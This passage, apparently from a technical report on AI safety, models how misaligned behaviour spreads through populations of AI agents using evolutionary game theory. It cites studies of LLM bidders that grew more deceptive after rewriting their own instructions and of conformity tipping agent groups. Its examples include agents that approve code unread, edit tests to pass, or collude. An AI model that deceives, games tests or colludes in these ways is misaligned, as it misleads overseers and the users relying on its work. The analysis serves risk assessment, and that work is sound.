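Introspection requires an agent to know what it would earn by switching. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds out by trying, and for simple learning methods the average result follows the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. This equation describes a very large population in which each type grows in proportion to both its share and the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population average.

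Cross learning, one of the simplest methods, shows where the link comes from. Let x be the probability that an agent misbehaves on a task. After each task, the agent makes its latest action more likely by moving that action's probability a fraction αR of the way to 1, where R is the reward, between 0 and 1, and α is the learning rate. Misbehaviour, which happens with probability x, raises x by αR(1 − x) and earns an average reward of R_A. Good behaviour lowers x by αRx and earns R_B on average. The expected change in x is therefore

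αx(1 − x)(R_A − R_B)

This is the replicator equation for two types, multiplied by α. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established the connection in 1997, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents it as the limit as the learning steps become vanishingly small. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two players who learn at the same time. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* derives more general linked equations for groups of learning agents, which reduce to the replicator form when the agents have perfect memory.

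The result does not give the odds of a takeover in a finite population, because x here is one agent's probability of misbehaving rather than the share of agents that misbehave, and the number of agents N does not appear. Chance still affects a single agent's training, but how much depends on the learning rate and the noise in the rewards, so neither the neutral benchmark of 1/N nor the formula for ρ follows.

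*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) models an infinitely large population of Cross learners, each with its own x (here, its probability of misbehaving). It also states that a Cross learner stops changing once x reaches 0 or 1. A Cross learner that never misbehaves therefore can't discover that misbehaving brings more reward, though learners that keep trying new actions can.

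Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, applies the replicator equation to training on human feedback. Two models compete for the approval of a judge, who usually rewards good behaviour over bad but may favour one model when both behave alike. Mattsson finds that an unbiased judge trains both models to be aligned, and concludes that a strongly biased one trains the disfavoured model to be misaligned. With the payoffs given, however, the favoured model would then also gain by misbehaving, and both models would cycle between good and bad behaviour instead of settling. Mattsson leaves finite populations to later work.

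### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile with its true skills, costs and delivery times, and neither was a perfect match for the client. A GPT-4o client chose the winner from the bidders' statements alone, and a GPT-4o auditor compared those statements with the profiles. One bidder then reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions once.

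The results below are for bidders whose instructions did not mention deception, and give the range across six models.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

All four measures rose for every model. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6 percent of contracts to 48 percent. The last row needs some caution because the "before" figures are the same as the paper's results for single-turn bidding, where the share of turns containing a falsehood should equal the share of sessions containing one.

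The experiment could not test the paper's description of deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy" because it had no population. No agent copied or replaced another, and only one bidder in each pair changed. The win rates measure payoff. Calculating invasion odds from them would also require an update rule, a population size and payoffs for other mixtures of honest and deceptive bidders. Deception was present in most sessions from the start, so it was not a rare mutation.

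Deception also may not be the only cause of the higher win rates, because an agent that rewrites its instructions may improve its pitch in other ways. In a smaller test, some bidders rewrote their instructions under guidance to stay honest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. It still made false claims, which appeared in a smaller share of its turns but were more numerous per session.

The experiment is evidence that individual learning can increase misbehaviour without any copying. To estimate the long-run share of deceptive agents, an assessor would need to know how often rewriting makes an honest agent deceptive and how often it does the reverse, but the published averages give only the net change.

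### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also change type because most of the others have, regardless of who scores higher. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of the positions that all the other agents held and asked each to choose one of two. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and received no reward. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of positions, almost all the choices fitted one formula. If x is the share of agents that hold the misaligned position, the chance that the next agent asked will choose it is

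P = 1/(1 + exp(−2κ(2x − 1 + h)))

Here κ is the strength of conformity (β in the paper), and h is the model's own bias, which is negative when it favors the aligned position. The curve has the same shape as the Fermi function but depends on the size of the majority, not on payoffs.

Suppose a hundred agents have κ = 2 and a mild preference for the aligned position, h = −0.1. At each step, one random agent chooses again, so the misaligned share tends to grow if P is greater than x and shrink if P is smaller.

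| Misaligned agents out of 100 | Chance that the next agent chooses the misaligned position | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | Stays near 1 |
| 10 | 2.7% | Falls |
| 50 | 40% | Falls |
| 60 | 59.9% | Almost level |
| 70 | 77% | Rises |
| 90 | 94% | Rises |

Agents tend to follow the majority, so a lone misaligned agent fails because the next agent to choose sees 99 percent of the population on the other side. The same conformity lets a group of 70 misaligned agents succeed, and the misaligned share climbs to about 97 percent. It stays there for a long time, even though every agent would lean towards the aligned position if asked without a majority to follow.

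Populations can get stuck like this only if κ is above 1 and the size of the bias, h, is below √(1 − 1/κ) − artanh(√(1 − 1/κ))/κ, which is about 0.27 for κ = 2. More than 60 percent of the pairs of positions met both conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for the Gemini model tested and about 30 percent for the ChatGPT model. "Misaligned" in the paper means contrary to the position that the group reaches from an even split, which may not be the one people would want. The agents also had no information except the list, so agents that can check evidence may conform less.

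A smaller group can tip the population into misalignment if its members never change their minds. In the example with κ = 2, the paper's equations give a tipping point of about 28 stubborn agents for every 100 regular ones. If 29 stubborn agents join and stay until the regular agents have switched, the population remains misaligned after the stubborn agents leave. A single stubborn agent would raise the average number of misaligned regular agents only from 1.4 to 1.5, so a test with one such agent would not reveal this risk.

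De Marzo and colleagues produced such a lasting shift by adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 regular ones. They report that fewer than 10 percent are enough in some cases. For renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50 because the model's bias was too strong.

The tipping point varies just as widely when agents meet in pairs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) rewarded paired agents for choosing the same name and showed each agent its own recent encounters. Once the population had settled on a name, the experimenters added agents committed to another. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five committed agents out of 24 were enough to overturn either of two names. With Llama 3 70B, one out of 48 could overturn the weaker name, but the stronger name required six. With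 Llama 2 70B, overturning the stronger name took a majority, 16 out of 24.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They argue that a rule in the simulation code favours the last name that matched, and that the models may be repeating what they learned about coordination games in training. Most of the models they questioned recognised the game and knew that repeating a successful choice was best. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) maintains that populations of language models can show genuine collective dynamics. A deployed population can tip whichever side is right, but if the behaviour comes from recognising a familiar game, the measured tipping points may not apply to other tasks.

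Knowing that agents benefit from coordinating also isn't enough to predict which option a group will choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" over "his" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the models' individual preferences were nearly identical. Groups could strengthen, create or reverse an individual preference, depending on their size. For one pair of words, simulated GPT-4o groups chose the favoured word in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 98 percent with a hundred and nearly all with a thousand. A pilot with a few agents may therefore not predict what a large deployment will do.

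### Testing whether fixation analysis applies

The sandboxed marker test from the previous section can also show whether takeover odds are the right measure. For this purpose, the markers are behaviours that agents can pick up by themselves, such as two equally good file-naming styles.

1. **Start with every agent using the same style, and count how often the other appears unprompted.** Fixation analysis works only if this is rare compared with the time a takeover attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts 2,000 updates and one update in a million introduces the missing style, only about one attempt in 500 is disturbed. In the conformity example, a fully aligned population would produce a misaligned choice about once in every 82 updates, so the assessor should measure long-run share or time to a threshold instead.

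2. **Vary how many agents use the second style, and check whether the others become more likely to adopt it.** If adoption doesn't depend on the number of users, the agents are learning independently. The assessor should then estimate u and w, and repeat the test with a behaviour that raises an agent's own score, because rewards may change both rates.

3. **Give both styles equal scores and start with several different numbers of users.** Under fitness-proportional selection or pairwise comparison, gains and losses should be equally likely at every count. If the more common style tends to gain, the agents are following the majority, and the assessor needs to find the tipping point, both for ordinary agents and for agents that never switch.

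4. **If the first test shows that missing styles stay missing, estimate γ(i) from the marker counts.** With these ratios, the formula for ρ works even for agents that follow the majority, as long as they change one at a time and the chances of gain and loss depend only on the current count. Neither standard rule would supply the right ratios.

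## How networks and noisy evaluations change the comparison

In the calculations so far, any agent could meet or copy any other. If agents work with and copy only a few neighbours, it also matters whether the system copies an agent first or removes one first. Suppose the company links its coding agents in a network where each agent has k neighbours and reviews their code. For each review, the reviewer loses c points and the neighbour gains b points, with b larger than c. A misaligned mutant approves everything unread, so it loses no points but still benefits from its neighbours' reviews.

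### Four update rules on a network

- Under birth-death updating, the system draws one agent from the whole network in proportion to fitness, and the copy replaces a random neighbour. This is the Moran process on a network.
- Under death-birth updating, the system removes a random agent, and the neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to fitness.
- Under neighbourhood imitation, a random agent considers its own type and those of all its neighbours, and picks one in proportion to fitness.
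- Pairwise comparison works as before, except that the role model is always a neighbour.

*Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* classes the first two as genetic processes and the last two as cultural ones, but we can infer little about a real system from these labels. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that death-birth can also describe social learning. The only difference from neighbourhood imitation is then that the agent's own fitness does not help it keep its type.

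### When helping spreads

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) calculates when selection favours helpers such as the honest reviewers, assuming weak selection and a population much larger than k. The table gives its results for three of the rules and applies them to a network where each agent has four neighbours and the benefit is five times the cost. The result for pairwise comparison comes from Wang and colleagues.

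| Rule | Selection favours helping if | Lone non-helper's odds at k = 4, b/c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | Never | Above 1/N |
| Death-birth | b/c > k | Below 1/N |
| Neighbourhood imitation | b/c > k + 2 | Above 1/N |
| Pairwise comparison | Never | Above 1/N |

The same misaligned reviewer is therefore at a disadvantage under death-birth updating and at an advantage under the other three rules. Death-birth updating can also favour agents that give up some of their own payoff to cover up their neighbours' bad work, because they count as helpers in this model whether or not their help is good for people.

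The effect on the odds is small when selection is weak. Ohtsuki and colleagues set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection intensity. Under death-birth, a lone non-helper's odds are approximately 1/N − w(b − kc)(N − 1)/(2N). With 1,000 agents, c = 1, b = 5, k = 4 and w = 0.0001, the odds are 0.095 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under neutral drift.

The approximation tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores loops in the network. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulations per setting on networks of 100 and 500 agents. The death-birth rule fitted the results well, but b/c > k was necessary but not sufficient, and the fit was worse for the smaller networks.

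In small populations the correction can reverse the result. For networks where everyone has k neighbours, Wang and colleagues give the exact death-birth threshold under weak selection as a benefit-to-cost ratio of k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), where N is the number of agents. With k = 4, the threshold is 4.3 for 100 agents but 6 for 20 agents. With the same k and fewer than 32 agents, a benefit of five times the cost is not enough, and all four rules favour the non-helper. If each agent's neighbours make up half the population or more, no benefit is large enough.

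If agents have different numbers of neighbours, an average can replace k. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* derives this for networks made up of communities, each with its own k. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that birth-death updating never favours helping from any starting arrangement, including those with several helpers.

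### Who competes with whom

The thresholds differ because different agents compete under each rule. Under death-birth, the neighbours of an empty place compete to fill it, so competitors are two steps apart. Types form clusters as they spread, and Ohtsuki and colleagues find that a helper has on average one more helper among its other neighbours than a competing non-helper has. The helper therefore gains an extra b and loses kc, so it is ahead if b > kc.

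Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, the number of helpers can change only where a helper and a non-helper are neighbours. On average, the helper has one more helper among its other neighbours than the non-helper does, but the non-helper also has the helper itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help on average, and the helper's payoff is lower by its cost of helping, kc.

Neighbourhood imitation mixes the two kinds of competition, because an agent's type competes with its neighbours' types, which also compete with one another. If h is the share of competition between agents two steps apart, the helper's average lead is hb − kc, so helping spreads in a large network if b/c > k/h. The value of h is 1 under death-birth, 0 under birth-death and pairwise comparison, and k/(k + 2) under neighbourhood imitation, so the threshold under neighbourhood imitation is k + 2.

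The same formula covers intermediate rules, in which Wang and colleagues let an agent consult only some of its neighbours. If an agent has four neighbours and gives its own payoff the same weight as each one it consults, the threshold in a large network is 6 when it consults all four, 7 when it consults three and 10 when it consults two. When it consults only one, the rule is pairwise comparison and helping never spreads. If the agent ignores its own payoff, the threshold is 4 whenever it consults at least two neighbours. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) finds the same division between one-step and two-step competition in games with any number of types.

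A system may also copy first in some steps and remove first in others. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, argue that natural populations do not strictly alternate births and deaths, and propose a mixed rule. If a share h of steps is death-birth and the rest are birth-death, the threshold is again k/h. With k = 4 and b/c = 5, more than 80 percent of the steps must be death-birth for selection to favour the honest reviewers.

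The order of copying and removal matters because it determines where selection acts. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers rules in which low fitness raises an agent's chance of removal. If the system copies a random agent and then removes one of its neighbours, favouring removal of the less fit, the condition for helping to spread is the same as under death-birth. If the system first removes an agent from anywhere in the network, favouring removal of the less fit, and then fills the place with a copy of a random neighbour, helping never spreads. An assessor therefore needs to know whether scores affect the first choice, made from the whole network, or the second, made among neighbours.

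When agents work in teams, it also matters which teams they consult. In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that ignore their own payoff and copy members of their teams. Suppose each agent belongs to three teams of four, and each team multiplies its members' contributions by r and shares the result equally. By their formula, contributing spreads under weak selection if r exceeds 2.8 when agents consult one member of each team, and 3.0 when they consult everyone. If they consult two or more members of a single team, r must exceed 4, which means a contributor's own share of the return is larger than its contribution.

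For other games on a very large network under weak selection, *Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs* (Karev, 2024) gives formulas, originally from Ohtsuki and Nowak, that convert the game into an equivalent one in a well-mixed population. In one example, where each agent has three neighbours (k = 3), an aligned agent earns 5 from an aligned partner and 0 from a misaligned one, while a misaligned agent earns 8 and 1 from the same partners. Neighbourhood imitation leaves these payoffs unchanged, so the misaligned type always does better. Death-birth raises the aligned agent's 0 to 2 and lowers the misaligned agent's 8 to 6, so each type does better when rare and the two coexist. The printed corrections for death-birth and imitation in Karev's second example omit the formula's denominator, so that example needs to be recalculated before reuse.

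### Hubs and the order of updating

Networks can change the odds even when payoffs don't depend on neighbours. A network is an amplifier of selection if it raises the takeover odds of fitter mutants and lowers those of less fit ones, compared with a well-mixed population. A suppressor does the reverse. The best-known example is the star, in which every agent except a central hub is a leaf, linked only to the hub. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Dew and Overton, 2025) examines why a star amplifies selection under birth-death and suppresses it under death-birth.

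The coding agent that edits tests has a 10 percent fitness advantage, which gives it about a 9 percent chance of taking over a well-mixed population of 100. The table shows its odds on a star network of the same size. Under pairwise comparison, an agent adopts its role model's type with a probability equal to the role model's share of the pair's fitness.

| Rule | Mutant in a random place | Mutant at the hub | Mutant at a leaf |
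|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 17% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Death-birth | 1.1% | 52% | 0.6% |
| Pairwise comparison | 1.1% | 55% | 0.6% |

Under birth-death updating, almost every new copy comes from a leaf and replaces the hub. A type has to take over the hub and then reproduce from there before another leaf replaces it, so its fitness counts twice, and a 10 percent advantage has the effect of one of about 21 percent. A mutant that starts at the hub usually disappears almost immediately. Under death-birth updating, most vacancies are at leaves. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, so the hub fills these vacancies whatever its fitness, and fitness matters only when the hub is replaced, which is rare.

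Pairwise comparison resembles death-birth here, although it resembled birth-death in the helping game. Two rules that agree on one network question may therefore disagree on another.

Dew and Overton explain the switch with a model in which births and deaths are separate events. A new copy can displace an existing agent, as in birth-death, or fill a place after an agent has died of other causes, as in death-birth. The natural death rate, which is the same for both types of agent, determines how often each kind of replacement happens. When the rate is zero, the model reproduces birth-death, and as the rate rises, the model approaches death-birth.

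For large stars, they find that the switch from amplifier to suppressor happens at a death rate below about 1/√N, where a resident's birth rate is 1. That bound is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000. In a very large star whose agents die of other causes at the same rate as residents reproduce, the mutant with the 10 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of taking over, according to their formula. Crashes and scheduled retirements would count as natural deaths in a population of AI agents, so a company that rarely retires agents could still have a suppressing star if it runs enough agents.

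The analysis covers only mutants that have a constant fitness advantage and start in a random place. If mutations arise during copying, most new mutants under birth-death appear at the hub, where their odds of taking over are poor. Dew and Overton also report earlier findings that small random networks mostly amplify selection under birth-death and suppress it under death-birth. As random networks grow, though, the odds under birth-death approach those of a well-mixed population, while on a star the difference between birth-death and death-birth does not shrink with size.

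### Scores based on a few test items

A score based on a few tasks can rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose the misaligned type can pass 70 percent of all possible tasks and the aligned type 60 percent. On ten tasks each, the misaligned agent might pass six and the aligned one seven. If agents copy only those with higher measured scores, the aligned type then gains a member even though it can pass fewer tasks overall.

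The table shows how often this happens in a well-mixed population of 100 when every comparison uses new, independently chosen tasks. The effective β is the selection intensity, per percentage point, at which the Fermi function would give the same ratio of losses to gains.

| Tasks per agent | Correct order | Reversed order | Effective β | Misaligned type's takeover odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% | 0.04 | 36% |
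| 10 | 60% | 24% | 0.09 | 60% |
| 100 | 92% | 6% | 0.28 | 94% |

The remaining comparisons are ties. With perfect measurement, the misaligned type would be certain to take over, so noise weakens what would otherwise be a strict selection rule. Adding tasks strengthens selection for whichever type the score favours, which is harmful if the score rewards misbehaviour.

Under fitness-proportional selection with fitness equal to the share of tasks passed, the misaligned type's takeover odds stay at about 14 percent whether the company uses one task or a hundred. The type's chance of being copied is proportional to its average score, and errors in individual scores largely cancel out.

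Noise also breaks the exact match between exponential fitness and the Fermi function in a well-mixed population. Suppose aligned agents always score 10, while a misaligned agent scores 5 or 15 with equal probability, so its average is also 10. With the Fermi function, the good and bad results cancel, and the misaligned agent's odds of taking over a population of 100 are the neutral 1 percent. With exponential fitness and β = ln 1.1, a score of 15 raises fitness by more than a score of 5 lowers it, so the odds are about 10 percent.

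Which games count towards an agent's score can matter as much as how many. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) shows that playing fewer randomly chosen partners makes individual payoffs vary more but doesn't change a type's average payoff. If the two agents being compared always play each other, however, the averages change too. In the helping game, a non-helper's average lead per game then rises from c to c + b/k, where k is now the number of games each agent plays.

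With only one game each, the comparison depends only on what the two types earn from each other. The colluder in the earlier three-agent example always loses to aligned agents head to head, and a head-to-head evaluation would never show how well colluders do together.

### Noise that all agents share

If the company gives every agent the same ten tasks, the errors no longer average out across agents. If it reuses those tasks in every round, a set that happens to suit the aligned type will favour it throughout. If it uses a new shared set each round, the noise changes all scores together. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*. In their model, a random shock with an average of zero changes the whole population's payoffs at each step.

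They find that shared shocks change how types spread under birth-death but not under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function. For example, a shock might make misaligned agents either twice or half as fit as aligned ones, with equal probability. For this case, the table shows the chance that the misaligned type gains a member minus the chance that it loses one, in percentage points.

| Misaligned share | Rule | Good round | Bad round | Average |
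|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Birth-death | +8.2 | −4.7 | +1.7 |
| 10% | Pairwise comparison | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 90% | Birth-death | +4.7 | −8.2 | −1.7 |
| 90% | Pairwise comparison | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

Under birth-death, each agent's chance of being copied depends on the population's total fitness. A good round for the misaligned type raises that total more when the type is common, so the type gains less from it than when it is rare. Noise shared within a type therefore helps whichever type is rarer and can keep both in the population. The Fermi function compares only two agents and treats equal leads and deficits symmetrically, so good and bad rounds cancel out.

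The main result assumes a large, well-mixed population, weak selection and exponential fitness. Under these conditions, death-birth and neighbourhood imitation behave like birth-death. A shock that raises or lowers all payoffs equally has no effect. With linear fitness, noise still gives an advantage to types whose payoffs fluctuate less than average.

The noise also has to be very large if selection is weak. In one of their examples, an aligned agent earns 1 from its own type and −1 from a misaligned agent, while a misaligned agent earns 8 from an aligned agent and 0 from its own type. At a selection intensity of 0.1, under their equation, the two types can coexist only if the standard deviation of each payoff is nearly four times the size of its average. This is consistent with Wang, Zhou and colleagues' observation that random payoffs can usually be replaced by their averages under weak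 selection. When selection is strong, noise about as large as the payoffs can be enough for coexistence.

### Applying the results to AI agents

The network thresholds, the star results and the effect of shared noise come from mathematics and simulations of abstract agents, not from experiments with AI systems. The helping thresholds are the hardest to apply, because they require weak selection, a fixed network and known values of b and c. Language-model agents may change partners or help only some neighbours, and a review that helps one agent may be useless to another.

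The sampling effects depend on fewer assumptions. Any system that compares agents on a few tasks will sometimes rank them in the wrong order, and an evaluator can measure how often by repeating the comparisons on new tasks. Running one set of trials where all agents get the same tasks and another where each agent's tasks are drawn separately would show whether the errors are common to all agents.

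An evaluator should also record where a test agent sits in the network. If the company's agents all copy from one shared template at the hub, a misaligned agent introduced at a leaf could have less than a 1 percent chance of taking over, while the same agent in the template's place would take over more than half the time. The marker test described earlier would reveal this difference if the evaluator ran it once at the hub and once at a leaf.

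## Repeated invasions, coexistence and the time a takeover takes

A population can still be at risk when any one misaligned agent is unlikely to take it over, because new misaligned mutants keep appearing. Aligned mutants can also retake a population that has become misaligned. A misaligned type can do harm for a long time while coexisting with aligned agents, even if it never takes over. An assessor therefore needs to know the misaligned type's long-run share of the population and how long it persists, as well as its takeover odds.

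### The long-run share when mutations are rare

When mutations are rare, as noted earlier, the population almost always consists of a single type. Let u be the probability that an update produces a misaligned mutant in an aligned population, and w the probability that it produces an aligned mutant in a misaligned one. A lone misaligned agent takes over with probability ρ_A, and a lone aligned agent wins back a misaligned population with probability ρ_B. If the population is misaligned for a share s of the time, switches in the two directions must be equally frequent in the long run:

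(1 − s) u ρ_A = s w ρ_B

If mutation is equally likely both ways, u and w cancel and the misaligned type's long-run share is

s = ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

This share depends only on the ratio of the two odds, which is easier to calculate than either of them. As shown earlier, ρ_B equals ρ_A multiplied by every ratio γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i), so

ρ_A/ρ_B = Πᵢ T⁺(i)/T⁻(i)

where i runs from 1 to N − 1. Under fitness-proportional selection, this is the product of the fitness ratios f_A/f_B, as Taylor and colleagues found. Under pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, it is exp(β × the sum of the leads), according to Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. Every count has equal weight here, whereas the low counts matter most for a single mutant's odds.

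The formula fails if new mutants appear while an earlier contest is still undecided. According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012), a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N), or about 0.002 for a hundred agents, is low enough for most games. If each type does better when it is rare, the rate must be below exp(−N)/√N, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for a hundred agents, which no real system could guarantee. It is still common in practice to assume that mutations are rare. *α-Rank*, a method for ranking AI agents, combines this assumption with pairwise copying to keep the calculation manageable.

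### A smaller reward for collusion

In the three-agent collusion game, two colluders who met earned 9 each. If they earn 6 instead and the other payoffs stay the same, a lone colluder still earns 1 while the aligned agents earn 2. With two colluders, each now averages 3.5 and the remaining aligned agent earns 2.

| | Fitness-proportional, fitness = payoff | Pairwise comparison, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
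| Lone colluder takes over | 0.241 | 0.231 |
| Lone aligned agent wins back the population | 0.276 | 0.140 |
| Colluders' long-run share | 47% | 62% |

In the long run, aligned agents prevail under fitness-proportional selection, but colluders prevail under pairwise comparison. An assessor who calculated only the first row would wrongly conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

The colluders are one point behind at the first count and 1.5 points ahead at the second. These differences sum to +0.5, so under the Fermi function ρ_A/ρ_B is exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The corresponding payoff ratios are 1/2 and 3.5/2, and their product is 0.875. The product is below 1 because a one-point difference changes a ratio more when both scores are low, which is when the colluders are behind.

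The Fermi function cannot reproduce the 47 percent at any β, because the sum of the differences is positive, so the colluders' share is above one half whenever β is above zero. Under fitness-proportional selection with fitness 1 + βπ, the colluders' share is slightly above one half for β below 1, exactly one half at β = 1, and below one half for larger β, approaching 47 percent as β grows. In the original game, with a joint payoff of 9, the colluders prevail under both rules.

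For games between pairs of agents, Antal and colleagues give a simple test of which type is more common. With the payoffs a, b, c and d defined earlier, the misaligned type is more common if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

This condition is met exactly when the misaligned type's lead with one member and its lead with N − 1 members add up to more than zero. An evaluator can measure both leads with the two tests described earlier. The condition applies at any selection intensity for update rules that depend only on payoff differences, including fitness-proportional selection with exponential fitness. With linear fitness, it applies only under weak selection.

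The condition also applies at any mutation rate, if mutation is equally likely in both directions. When the condition is exactly tied, each type has the same lead over the other when it has j members, so the two types are interchangeable and each has a share of one half. Raising a or b from there gives the misaligned type the larger share. More frequent mutation only brings the shares closer together. In the altered collusion game under pairwise comparison, the colluders' share falls from 62 percent to 61 percent if one update in a hundred assigns a random type, and to 57 percent if one in ten does.

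The condition can also change with population size. In one example from Antal and colleagues, the payoffs are a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. If A is the misaligned type, it is the less common type in populations of up to 17 and the more common one from 19 upwards, so the result of a pilot with 15 agents would not hold for a deployment of 20. The pilot's result would also depend on the selection rule. With 15 agents and rare mutations, the misaligned type's long-run share is 18 percent under pairwise comparison with β = 1, but 68 percent under fitness-proportional selection with fitness equal to payoff. The share is higher under fitness-proportional selection because that rule depends on payoff ratios, and the misaligned type is ahead when payoffs are low, where the same lead is a larger ratio.

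### Unequal mutation

If mutation is more likely in one direction, the misaligned type prevails when u/w is greater than ρ_B/ρ_A. In the altered collusion game, that threshold is 1.14 under fitness-proportional selection and 0.61 under pairwise comparison. Which type prevails therefore depends on the selection rule only if u/w is between these values.

Outside that range, mutation can matter much more than the selection rule. If aligned agents turn into colluders ten times as often as the reverse, the colluders' share is 90 percent under the first rule and 94 percent under the second. If the reverse change is ten times as common, the shares are 8 and 14 percent. In this case, an assessor who can measure only one thing more precisely should probably choose the mutation rates.

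García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that a sufficiently skewed mutation ratio can reverse any disadvantage in the game at any finite selection intensity β. They also note that the condition for this reversal depends directly on population size and β, but only on the logarithm of the mutation ratio. If the misaligned type is on average a tenth of a point behind in a population of a hundred, with β = 1, mutation towards it would have to be about 20,000 times as likely as mutation away from it for it to prevail.

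With more than two types, the outcome also depends on which types can mutate into which. García and Traulsen simulated eight strategies for a repeated game of cooperation and defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, was the most common over a wide range of selection intensities. When a mutation could change only one of a strategy's three instructions (its first move, its reply to cooperation or its reply to defection), that range was much narrower, and unconditional defection overtook tit for tat at a much lower intensity. Similarly, a fine-tuning run may produce some misaligned types directly and others only through intermediate ones, so an assessor shouldn't assume that all mutations are equally likely.

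### Rankings that change with selection intensity

With only two types, the Fermi function gives the same type the larger long-run share at every β. With three or more, the type with the largest share may change with β, because the shares depend on several takeover odds at once. Suppose ten agents follow pairwise comparison, and mutations are rare and equally likely between all types. A misaligned type scores 0.1 points more than either of two aligned types when the two share a population, and one aligned type scores a full point more than the other.

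| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned type | 35% | 55% |
| Better aligned type | 41% | 41% |
| Other aligned type | 23% | 4% |

Under weak selection, the better aligned type is the most common because its large lead over the other aligned type outweighs its small deficit against the misaligned type. As selection becomes stronger, the outcome depends less on the size of a lead and more on which type has it, so the misaligned type, which is ahead of both others, becomes the most common. The exponential version of fitness-proportional selection gives the same shares.

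Such changes are common. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) generated random games between pairs of agents. With three types and the Fermi function, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games, and the proportion rose quickly as they added types. They also proved that the ranking can change at intermediate intensities even when very weak and very strong selection produce the same ranking. Simulations at only a low and a high β could therefore miss the change.

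One example is a public goods game with three types: cooperators, defectors, and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors overtake them under moderate selection. This happens under fitness-proportional selection with both exponential and linear fitness.

When payoffs come from groups of three or more, the ranking of just two types can depend on the exact shape of the imitation function. Wu, García and colleagues compared the Fermi function with a rescaled error function, which has almost the same S-shape. In one three-player game, the same type was more common at every selection intensity under the Fermi function, but the ranking reversed under the error function. The results differ because the two curves approach 0 and 1 at different rates when payoff leads and deficits are very large.

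### Mutants that fail alone but succeed together

In one of the earlier games between pairs, selection opposed a lone mutant's invasion but favoured its takeover. In *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, Molina and Earn (2021) construct games for any population size in which this happens even if the mutant's behaviour differs from the residents' by an arbitrarily small amount.

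In their main example, 200 agents play in random groups of five. Each agent decides how much to contribute to a shared benefit, which equals the square of the group's total contribution. It also loses an amount that rises with its own contribution. The residents all contribute 0.257. A lone mutant that contributes slightly more or less scores below the residents, but by the paper's equations two such mutants score above them, and the lead grows with each additional mutant.

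The simulations ran ten million times for each mutant and used a rule with the same ratio of losses to gains as the Fermi function at β = 1. Under this rule, the exact formula gives a mutant that contributes either 0.1 more or 0.1 less than the residents about a 1.5 percent chance of taking over, three times the neutral benchmark. An evaluator would have to test at least two mutants together to discover their advantage.

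Molina and Earn also identify games in which, however large the population, some selection processes favour such mutants and others oppose them. They define a selection process broadly, requiring only that the type with higher average fitness is expected to grow. Fitness-proportional selection and pairwise comparison with the Fermi function favour the same very small changes in behaviour, because selection on them is weak. But binary tournament selection based on average scores would give the lone mutant in the example no chance, because it starts with a lower average score than the residents. In a large enough population, the choice of process doesn't matter if the mutants still have the lower average score when only one resident is left.

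### How long a takeover takes

Two rules with identical takeover odds can need different numbers of updates, because the average length of a successful takeover by one mutant depends on how often the count changes as well as on the ratios γ(i):

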